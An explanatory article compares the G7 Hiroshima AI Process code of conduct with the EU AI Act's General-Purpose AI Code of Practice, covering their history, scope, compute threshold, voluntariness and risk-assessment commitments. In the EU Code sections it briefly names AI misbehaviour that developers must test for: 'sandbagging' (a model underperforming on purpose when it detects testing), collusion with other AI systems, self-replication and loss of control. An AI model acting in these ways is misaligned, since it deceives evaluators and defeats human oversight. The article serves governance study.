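# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

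## What are the Hiroshima AI Process and the EU Code of Practice?

The Hiroshima AI Process (the Hiroshima Process) is a Group of Seven (G7) initiative on governing advanced artificial intelligence that began in May 2023. Its main product is a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, dated 30 October 2023 (the Hiroshima Code). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) is a European Union document dated 10 July 2025. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the part of the EU's AI Act that governs general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots.

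The two codes reach many of the same companies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. In April 2025, all four were also among the first seventeen organisations to publish reports on how they apply the Hiroshima Code, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US civil society group. These companies describe their risk management twice, to different readers. Whether anyone can compare the two descriptions, or accept one in place of the other, depends a good deal on what kind of document each code is.

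### The Hiroshima Process from 2023 to 2026

The G7 is a forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The G7 cannot make laws. Its presidency rotates yearly, and Japan held it in 2023, when generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) had just come into wide use.

In their Hiroshima summit communiqué of 20 May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI and hold discussions by the end of the year. The ministers were to work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body for economic policy, and the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that runs practical projects. The leaders suggested topics ranging from copyright to disinformation. They accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members"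 but stressed "interoperability", roughly the ability of different countries' rules to work together.

As an interim step, the G7 (2023) digital and technology ministers endorsed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI on 7 September 2023. The main texts came on 30 October, a little over five months after the Hiroshima summit and two days before the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit. In a short statement, the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed eleven guiding principles and the Hiroshima Code, which turns the principles into eleven more detailed actions, and called on developers to commit to the code.

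The leaders also wanted a wider policy framework by the end of the year, and on 1 December 2023 the G7 (2023) ministers endorsed one. The Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework has four parts:

- the OECD report on generative AI;
- the guiding principles;
- the Hiroshima Code;
- cooperation on projects, such as a competition for ideas to counter disinformation.

Most of this already existed. In December, the ministers added the project work and a version of the principles for "all AI actors". This version extends the original eleven principles beyond developers, as far as they fit, and adds a twelfth on digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. The framework's date sometimes causes confusion because the European Commission's *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), a page dated 30 October, lists all four parts.

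At that point there was no way to tell whether a developer that endorsed the code was following it. Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, made this its priority. In March 2024 the ministers planned "tools and mechanisms for monitoring" the code's application in an annex entitled *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, and the G7 working group then asked the OECD to develop them. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries between July and September, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The G7 settled the text in December 2024 and the OECD put the questionnaire online on 7 February 2025, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. This is the reporting framework, now in version 2.0,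 dated May 2026. It is a weak form of monitoring, since organisations choose whether to take part and write their own answers.

Japan meanwhile sought support outside the G7. On 2 May 2024, at an OECD meeting in Paris, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the "spirit" of the process. It began with 49 countries and regions, according to *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and one region, according to the Japanese ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). By March 2026 it had 66 countries and regions. A parallel Partners' Community, which dates from February 2025, had 38 companies and other bodies by then.

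Membership requires little of a government. In the action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted in Tokyo, members and partners offer workshops, seminars, courses and web pages, as well as a joint study of how the Hiroshima Process fits with other governance frameworks. None of them commits to passing a law or making companies report. The figure of 66 therefore measures diplomatic support, not uptake among organisations. CAIDP counted 25 organisations that had published reports by 4 May 2026.

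### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU started with legislation, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Act was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, which the law firm DLA Piper sets out in *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Its chapter on general-purpose AI models covers providers, the companies that place these models on the EU market. Article 53 requires every provider to keep documentation and have a copyright policy. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risk.

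Legislators worded these duties broadly so that they would not go out of date, but this left companies uncertain about how to comply. The EU usually resolves such uncertainty with a technical standard from a European standards body. A standard can take years, as Prović (2025) points out in *From Code to Compliance*, and the duties were due to begin in August 2025, so the EU used a code of practice as a faster substitute.

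The mandate for the Code of Practice comes from Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 56 Codes of Practice*. It requires the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, to encourage and facilitate such codes, "taking into account international approaches", a phrase broad enough to include the Hiroshima Code. The codes must cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and were due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code had existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have set common rules itself, as the companies that took part in the drafting knew.

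Thirteen independent experts chaired the work and wrote the text. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented in workshops and in writing over eleven months. The experts went through three drafts before the final version, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The Commission published the result on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline and just over three weeks before the duties began. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, later confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission may go further by formally approving a code and giving it "general validity" throughout the Union.

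The EU Code has three chapters, each with its own authors. The Transparency chapter contains a form for providers to record the required information about a model, and the Copyright chapter explains how to create a policy that respects EU copyright law. Both chapters are for all providers, except that providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the transparency duties. The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments and covers only models with systemic risk.

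The duties began on 2 August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them only after one year for new models and two years for models already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The first of those periods ended in August 2026.

### Systems, models and the compute threshold

The G7 addressed the Hiroshima Code to developers of "advanced AI systems". The text, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications publishes in *Documents of Achievement*, explains the term as the most advanced AI systems, "including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses.) This explanation nearly repeats the term and includes no test of size or capability and no procedure for deciding who is covered, so each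 organisation decides for itself. The G7 also opened the code to universities, civil society and public bodies. As a result, the first group of reporting organisations included Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea as well as OpenAI.

The EU AI Act regulates models, which are only one component of a system. A chatbot service, for example, combines a model with an interface, filters and perhaps a search tool. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used for research or prototyping until a company places them on the market. Generality is hard to measure. Under a rough guide in the Act's preamble, quoted in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model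 should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) and was trained on a large amount of data.

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it. The Hiroshima Code also mentions "systemic risks", in a passage on the risks that developers should work with others to reduce, but the G7 did not define the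 term there.

Regulators need something easier to check than a comparison with the best models in the world, and the Act supplies a number. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the training of a language model at about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would land just over the line:

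6 × 10^11 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

A provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission, and the duties on systemic risk apply. The threshold is a presumption about capability, based on the amount of computation used to train the model, which tends to increase with what the model can do. It does not involve testing the model or finding that it is dangerous. The Commission may also designate a model as subject to the same duties, based on criteria such as its training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces these criteria in *CHAPTER V*. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

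The threshold may not pick out the intended models well. The experts who wrote the EU Code expected the Safety and Security chapter to concern 5 to 15 providers at any time, but by Prović's figures, about 33 models exceeded the threshold in July 2025. She calls the threshold a crude proxy. The gap is smaller than it looks because one provider may have several models. However, it is likely to widen, because a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow, including models that have fallen well behind the best. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

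### Two senses of "voluntary"

Officials describe both codes as voluntary, and they mean different things by it.

The G7 offers the Hiroshima Code to developers as "voluntary guidance". They may legally ignore it, and those that endorse it but fall short answer to no regulator under it. Some of its language is severe. For instance, it says organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. But the G7 created no body to decide when a system does so, and the pressure to comply comes from publicity and other companies' example. The governments presented the code as something to follow while they worked on more lasting rules, and they left each jurisdiction free to implement the code's actions in its own way. A country could write the actions into law, but the code does not require it to.

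Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but any developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must comply with the AI Act or risk fines. Signing gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. According to a passage of the Code quoted by Paul, Weiss, it helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". The Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance by other means.

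xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for example, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider loses the benefit of any chapter it opts out of, so xAI has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, but the Act still applies to the models it offers in the EU.

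Although the code is voluntary, Prović expected that providers who did not follow it might face closer scrutiny, and that most would find it the practical way to comply. She works at the AI Office, which carries out that scrutiny, but she wrote in a personal capacity. The list of signatories fits her forecast fairly well. By September 2026 the code had 21 full signatories, including most of the large American developers, and xAI had signed part of it.

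The EU supports both texts. In *G7 nations create working group to establish common AI standards*, the Institution of Engineering and Technology lists the EU among the parties that agreed the Hiroshima summit text. IISD, a sustainable development institute, recorded that the presidents of the European Council and the Commission represented the EU at the 2024 summit. France, Germany and Italy are both G7 members and EU member states, where the AI Act is law. The other four G7 governments have endorsed the Hiroshima Code but not the EU one, although their companies become subject to the AI Act as soon as they place a general-purpose AI model on the European market.

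## What does the Hiroshima Code of Conduct ask developers to do?

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. It opens with a preamble on scope and values, then lists eleven actions, each with a one-sentence heading and a few paragraphs of explanation. Actions 1 to 6, on the risks of a developer's own systems, take up most of the text.

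Some of the Code's wording closely matches the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains eight voluntary commitments that several AI companies agreed to that July. In the same document, the Biden administration promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. The G7 published the Hiroshima Code three months later. It covers more topics than the American commitments, generally in weaker terms.

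### Testing for risk (Action 1)

Under Action 1, developers should take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks at every stage from development to use. In practice this mostly means testing. Developers should combine internal tests with independent external ones and use several methods. The only method the G7 names is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Developers should test in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, especially before release, and take appropriate steps to reduce any problems they find.

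The code lists seven kinds of risk for developers to consider when they design these tests:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a system making it easier for people, including those outside governments, to develop or obtain weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, with a note that these can also be useful for defence;
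- risks to health and safety, including from systems that use tools, control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- risks to society, individuals and communities, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation and, again, harm to privacy;
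- an event that sets off a chain reaction, with serious effects on as much as a whole city, field of activity or community.

The first five entries expand on five entries in the White House document, and the G7 added the last two. Much of the list also appears in the preamble to the EU AI Act.

Some of these risks are easier to test for than others. A laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice plan a cyberattack, and can repeat the test on the next model. But damage to democratic values depends on who uses a system and for what, so a test before release can reveal little about it. The code doesn't specify tests or scales for any of the seven risks, and it doesn't rank them.

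Developers "commit to devote attention" to these risks, but only "as appropriate". A company that makes translation software can reasonably skip the risks related to nuclear weapons, but the developer of a leading chatbot could skip them too, and the code does not require it to explain why.

The G7 left independent external testing just as open, without defining independence or specifying how much access outside testers should have. The wording would cover both a contractor who tries out the finished product for a week and a government institute that studies the model for months before release.

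Action 1 also covers record-keeping. Developers should "seek to enable traceability", so that someone can later work out which datasets, processes and decisions produced the system. They should document their tests and safeguards and keep their technical documentation up to date. These records would help an outside investigator, but the code gives nobody a right to see them.

### After release (Actions 2 to 4)

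Under Action 2, developers should monitor released systems for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse, and take appropriate action. The G7 also encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and to work with others to fix the causes. Any channel for reporting vulnerabilities should be open to a wide range of people.

The G7 was especially cautious about rewarding people who find flaws. Organisations "are encouraged to consider" helping users and outsiders to report problems, for example through bounties or prizes. The companies that signed the White House text had already committed to setting up such schemes or including AI systems in their existing ones. Action 2 also doesn't define an incident or set a time limit for dealing with one, so a developer that takes six months to fix a serious flaw can still claim to have followed it.

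Action 3 concerns what developers tell the public. They should publish a transparency report on every "new significant release" and keep it up to date. Companies often call such a document a model card or system card. The G7 suggests four kinds of content:

- details of the evaluations for safety, security and societal risks and for risks to human rights;
- what the system can do, and any limits that affect its proper use;
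- an assessment of its effects on safety and society, such as bias or threats to privacy;
- the results of the red-teaming that helped the developer decide whether the system was ready to leave development.

A report should be clear enough for users, and for companies that build the system into their own services, to interpret its output. (These reports on single releases are separate from the OECD reporting framework, which covers the code as a whole.)

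The four items are only examples and have no set format. One developer could publish its scores on named tests and the methods it used, while another could publish a paragraph stating that it had tested for cyber risks and found them acceptable. Both could call what they published "meaningful information", which is the code's only general standard for the contents. For this reason, the legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) recommend a standard template in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, and suggest modelling it on the form that British public bodies use to describe their algorithms.

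Under Action 4, developers should share information with other developers, governments, civil society and academics. This includes evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Sharing information on these attempts is useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well work on another's. Developers should also set up or join bodies that work on shared standards and good practice.

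The G7 asks developers to share the same information with public authorities, again "as appropriate". It does not name an authority or describe what would make a report urgent. It also says that reporting should protect intellectual property, which gives companies a defensible reason to withhold information. Habuka and Socol de la Osa recommend a common format for incident reports so that developers can learn from each other's failures.

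### Governance and security (Actions 5 and 6)

Under Action 5, developers should adopt policies for managing risk, publish them and update them regularly. The policies should cover accountability within the organisation and ways to assess and prevent risks. Staff should know their duties and receive training if necessary. Where appropriate, developers should also disclose their privacy policies, including those for users' prompts and the output users receive.

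Outsiders can check whether a company has published a policy, but the company decides what the policy says. The G7 calls for "a risk management framework" without naming one, although suitable candidates existed or were in development. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework, published in January 2023, and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published that December.

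The security measures in Action 6 are the most concrete in the code. They centre on a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers should therefore keep the weights in a secure environment with limited access. They should also assess their cybersecurity risks, have a process for managing vulnerabilities and review their security regularly.

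The code also asks developers to have a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who plans to leak the weights. This programme should be "consistent with" the protection the organisation gives its most valuable trade secrets, a phrase that also appears in the White House commitments. A company that protects its trade secrets poorly can therefore meet the standard while protecting its models just as poorly.

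Action 6 is less relevant to models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It is meant to prevent theft and "unsanctioned release", and a developer that publishes its own weights has sanctioned the release. Any risks from publication fall under Action 1, which leaves much to developers' discretion.

### Wider goals (Actions 7 to 11)

Under Action 7, developers should help people recognise AI-generated content. Where technically feasible, they should use watermarks (signals embedded in the content) or similar methods to identify the service or model that produced it, but they need not identify the user. They should also try to provide tools for checking whether a given text or image came from their system. The G7 extended the American commitment, which covered only sound and images, to content in general.

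Under Action 8, developers should prioritize research on reducing risks, including how to protect children and prevent bias. Under Action 9, they should support digital literacy and prioritize building AI that helps with problems in fields such as climate change, health and education. It would be hard to show that a large company had ignored Action 9, since most can point to a project in one of these fields.

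In Action 10, the G7 encourages developers to contribute to international technical standards, for example on watermarking and testing, and to use them where appropriate.

Action 11 covers the data that goes into a system. The G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of training data to reduce harmful bias, and to have safeguards for privacy and intellectual property, including copyright. Possible measures include training methods that preserve privacy and tests to ensure that a system does not reveal confidential data. The word "should" appears only once in Action 11, in a sentence telling organisations to comply with applicable law, which already binds them.

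### The guiding principles

The G7 published the code together with a shorter text, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. Its eleven principles have nearly identical headings to the code's eleven actions, and much of the explanation is the same. Unlike the code, the principles don't list risks, suggest what transparency reports should contain, or mention bounties, staff training or an insider threat programme.

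The code is more detailed than the principles, but not always stricter. The principles call for developers to support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", while the code lists transparency as one of several measures that developers "could" take. The preambles also differ. Under the principles, organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "enable" criminal misuse, but the code replaces "enable" with "promote". The code's wording is narrower because many systems could enable a crime without promoting it, though the change may be an accident of drafting.

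The December 2023 version, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, contains the eleven headings without the explanations and applies them "when and as relevant and appropriate". A hospital that uses a chatbot, for example, can watch for errors and misuse but cannot secure the weights of another company's model.

Under the twelfth principle, people should look for ways to improve their own and others' digital literacy, where appropriate, including awareness of how advanced AI can worsen problems such as disinformation. In the accompanying policy framework, the G7 added that users of open-source systems are not exempt. This clarification is useful because the original developer may be unable to monitor how a model is used once someone has downloaded it and runs it on their own computers. The December text added nothing to the code, which still has eleven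 actions and applies only to developers.

### What the developer decides

The code uses "must" once, in a sentence on states' duty to respect international human rights law. For organisations, the wording ranges from "commit" through "should" to "are encouraged to consider". The code uses "appropriate" 33 times.

Developers should follow the actions "in line with a risk-based approach", which means that greater risks call for greater effort. This is sensible, since a small firm with a modest model should not have to test as much as OpenAI. But under the code, developers judge for themselves how great the risk is. A developer that assumes its system is safe can therefore justify running only a few tests, which are unlikely to show that the assumption is wrong.

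The Hiroshima code sets no capability threshold for deciding which systems need the most thorough testing. The White House commitments had a rough one. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The G7 did not adopt this test, so its code applies to more organisations but does not define a category of systems that clearly need full testing.

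The Code also has no rule for when a risk is too high. Under Action 1, testing and mitigation should seek to ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", while the preamble sets the limit at "substantial risks". The G7 defined neither term and did not explain how they relate. For example, two companies might run the same test and find that their models give a novice some help in making a biological weapon. One might delay its release for months to add safeguards, while the other decides that the help is minor and releases its model the next day. Both could report that they follow Action 1, because each has identified, evaluated and responded to a risk.

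The code sets no deadlines for starting to apply the actions, publishing a report or fixing a flaw. It also has no supervisor to ask, so a developer that is unsure what an action requires must decide for itself.

The G7 does not appear to have tightened the code's text since October 2023, although the leaders' statement that accompanied it said the G7 would review and update both the principles and the code as necessary. The version on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in February 2026 still had the original wording. CAIDP's page on the Hiroshima Process, with figures up to May 2026, mentions a revision of the reporting framework but none of the code.

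### The case for and against a loose text

The Government of Japan (2024) defended the general wording in *The Hiroshima AI Process*, explaining that the texts are somewhat abstract so that people with different perspectives can agree on them. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council, thought that including as much detail as the code does was "a great achievement", given the need for consensus.

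When Habuka and Socol de la Osa surveyed the G7's AI policies, the EU had passed a comprehensive law and Canada was drafting one, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred lighter rules, mostly for particular sectors. A code with strict thresholds would have forced some of these governments to accept another's approach. The code's looser text lets each of them use it in its own way, and Japan has built the guiding principles into its guidelines for business.

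The two scholars value the code as "common guidance" for companies that operate under all these regimes. They argue that it can matter without being binding. Companies may follow it as good governance or because they expect regulation, buyers may refer to it in contracts, and courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for harm. This is plausible, but buyers and courts need wording clear enough to establish a breach. A customer that requires its supplier to do "appropriate" testing would have trouble proving that the supplier had not done so.

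They also compared the code with policy documents from across the G7 and found a large overlap, which they take as a sign that the different systems can work together. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because general language will overlap with almost any serious policy on AI. Some of the agreement with the American documents they discuss was also inevitable, since those include the White House commitments, which share much of their wording with the code.

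The code is fairly specific compared with earlier statements of AI principles. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a workshop that Google organised with two universities, singles out the code for making clear who is responsible and what they should do. It suggests that this clarity helped companies adopt the code quickly, and quotes a November 2023 statement by Anthropic that the code "will inform" its practices. That is a weak commitment, however, and gives little indication of what the company changed.

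Others judged the code by what a developer would need in order to apply it. The research firm Forrester gave its 2023 analysis, Forrester's *The G7 AI Guidelines*, the subtitle "Long On Good Intentions, Short On Detail And Substance". Habuka and Socol de la Osa support the Hiroshima Process and still conclude that the code's "lack of specificity" limits its practical use. The gaps they identify include:

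- a definition of advanced AI systems, with criteria such as computing power or the size of the training data;
- a fuller list of typical risks, and categories of systems according to how much harm they could do;
- common procedures for audits, and certification for high-risk systems;
- ways for people to get an explanation or compensation when an AI system harms them;
- rules for governments' own use of AI.

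CAIDP objects to the code being voluntary, so more precise wording would not satisfy it. In June 2025 it called the first company reports a meaningful step towards accountability, but argued that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law.

The need for consensus justifies some of the code's gaps but not others. Governments with different laws would struggle to agree on how much risk is too much, because the answer determines which products companies may sell. They could agree much more easily on a template for transparency reports, a definition of an incident or a standard description of a test. None of these would require a country to ban or permit anything, and each would make it easier to tell a careful developer from a careless one. The G7 has been slow to take up even this kind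 of work. In October 2026, three years after the code came out, its digital ministers agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*.

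## What does the EU Code require for models with systemic risk?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk, but gives no step-by-step procedure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets one out over 40 pages, with ten commitments, more detailed measures under each, a glossary and four appendices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

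| Commitment | What signatories agree to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Write, follow and update a document on how they manage systemic risk |
| 2. Risk identification | Work out which systemic risks a model poses |
| 3. Risk analysis | Study and estimate each of those risks |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Decide whether the risks are acceptable, and whether to proceed |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Make the model's behaviour and use safer |
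| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model from theft and unauthorised release |
| 7. Model Reports | Report to the AI Office on each model |
| 8. Responsibility | Assign responsibility and resources within the company |
| 9. Serious incidents | Track, document and report them |
| 10. Documentation and transparency | Keep records and publish summaries where necessary |

A developer that has signed the chapter and is training a new flagship model will go through the first seven commitments roughly in order, repeating some of them.

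### Writing the Framework

The developer starts with a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), a document on how it manages systemic risk in all its models. The Framework has to cover:

- the points at which the company will run quick tests, for instance after a certain amount of training;
- the systemic risk tiers, and how the company will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable;
- the safeguards that each tier would call for;
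- estimates of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached;
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead, and how;
- who is responsible for what, and how the company will update the document.

The estimates can be date ranges or probabilities, as long as the company explains its assumptions. They give the AI Office some warning of dangerous capabilities before a model has them. The AI Office can also compare them with what later happens to judge how well a company understands the direction of its own research.

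Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They must then confirm their Framework, which means obtaining the necessary internal approvals, within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirmation.

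Once the model is on the market, the developer must review the Framework at least every 12 months. It checks whether staff have followed the Framework and whether it is adequate for the models the developer expects to have over the next year. The developer must review it sooner if there is good reason to think it no longer works, such as a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, including a competitor's.

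Commitment 8 covers who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. A company can meet most of it by having a board committee oversee systemic risk and by assigning monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. An executive who also had to meet a launch date would have a reason to play down a bad test result. The company must also provide enough staff, money and computing power, and promote a healthy "risk culture". One sign of such a culture is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks.

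### Choosing the risks

Every signatory must assess four "specified" systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to design or obtain a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
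- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer must also look for other risks. It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, damage to mental health, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to animals. The developer must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts and other bodies endorsed by the AI Office for this purpose.

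It then checks each risk on the list against the Act's definition of systemic risk. It also considers other features, such as whether the harm could happen faster than anyone could respond, or would be hard to reverse. To help developers find causes, Samwald and colleagues list 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors. These include the ability to automate AI research, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and the number of people who use the model.

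Under that definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which could exclude some serious harms. Sexual images of children are among the chapter's examples of risks to consider, but a developer could argue that this risk is not specific to advanced capabilities if much weaker models can already produce such images. The developer would then have to explain in its Model Report how it reached that conclusion. It cannot use this argument to avoid assessing any of the four specified risks.

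For each risk that remains, the developer writes one or more scenarios describing how the harm might happen. For example, a cyber offence scenario might involve a criminal gang using the model to find a flaw in hospital software and write a program to exploit it. The number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate".

### Analysing each risk

The analysis has five elements, which can overlap and which the developer may need to repeat.

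The developer first gathers **model-independent information**, meaning evidence about the risk that does not come from testing the model. For the hospital scenario, this could include records of past attacks, interviews with security experts and research on what competing models can do.

The developer then runs **model evaluations**. These might include a set of hacking tasks or an "uplift" study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who do not. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of tasks will only reveal abilities that someone thought to look for.

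In **risk modelling**, the developer traces how the model could lead to harm. For example, a gang attacking a hospital might need to find a flaw, write a program to exploit it, get the program into the hospital's network and avoid detection. If the model helps only with the first step, and the gang already finds that step easy, the model may add little risk even if its test score is high.

**Risk estimation** then assigns a probability and a severity to the harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents this as a change from current practice, in which companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. The change may be small, because the estimate does not have to be a number. A company could give ranges for the probability and the damage in euros, but it could also rate the risk "moderate", which is hard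 to prove wrong.

**Post-market monitoring** continues until the developer retires the model. It can include user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, and checks of public forums for signs of misuse. The developer must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Access includes any available "chain of thought", the intermediate text a model produces as it works through a problem.

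The developer may not train its models on these evaluators' tests without permission. It also may not take legal or technical action against them for testing or publishing, provided they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. The developer can delay publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless the case is exceptional.

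### How good the evaluations must be

A model can do badly on a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to bring the ability out. Appendix 3 contains standards for telling these cases apart. The standards apply to the full assessment that a developer carries out before release, but not to the quick tests during development.

Evaluations must be rigorous in three respects. Their results should be as accurate as possible within the test setting, which calls for, for example, large enough samples and checks that the answers were not in the model's training data. The results should also indicate how the model would behave outside the test. Finally, other researchers should be able to get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

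Testers must also try seriously to bring out everything the model can do, which the chapter calls elicitation. They should at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario. For example, if a criminal gang would give the model hacking tools and a week of computing time, it would not be enough to test the model on a few questions without that help. Testers should also give the model the kind of tools it is likely to have in ordinary use, and guard against "sandbagging", where a model performs worse than it can because it has detected that it is being tested.

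If the developer's case depends on its safeguards, it must test them too, including against attempts to get around them. The evaluation team needs relevant expertise, enough computing power and suitable access to the model. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for testing most risks with most methods. A company that wants to release a model a few days after finishing it would have trouble meeting that standard unless it can rely on earlier tests.

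External evaluators must also evaluate the model before release. They need expertise in both the risk and this kind of testing, and must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. A firm that earns most of its income from the developer would presumably not qualify.

The first of two exceptions applies when a developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, but could not appoint any. It can then go ahead without them, but must allow for the additional uncertainty when it judges the risk. A developer could exploit this exception by setting an unreasonably high bar for expertise, although it must justify its use of the exception in the Model Report.

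The second exception is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The developer must know the reference model well, expect no materially different risk scenarios from the new model, and find that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. A reference model released before July 2025 does not need to have gone through the full process, as long as the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception will rarely help with new flagship models, which companies release because they are more capable. It is more useful for smaller and cheaper models.

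### Tiers, margins and the decision to proceed

The developer now compares its results with the systemic risk tiers in its Framework. It must define tiers for each of the four specified risks, but may use other criteria for a different risk if tiers are unsuitable. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and can also include its tendencies or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to add another.

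The developer must also apply a safety margin, which should allow for tests that missed something, safeguards that fail, and improvements to the model after the assessment. Suppose the developer sets a cyber tier at 60% of a set of expert hacking tasks, with a margin of ten percentage points. A model that solves 54% is below the tier but inside the margin, so the developer should treat it as having reached the tier and apply the safeguards the Framework calls for. These figures are invented, because the chapter contains no number for either a tier or a margin.

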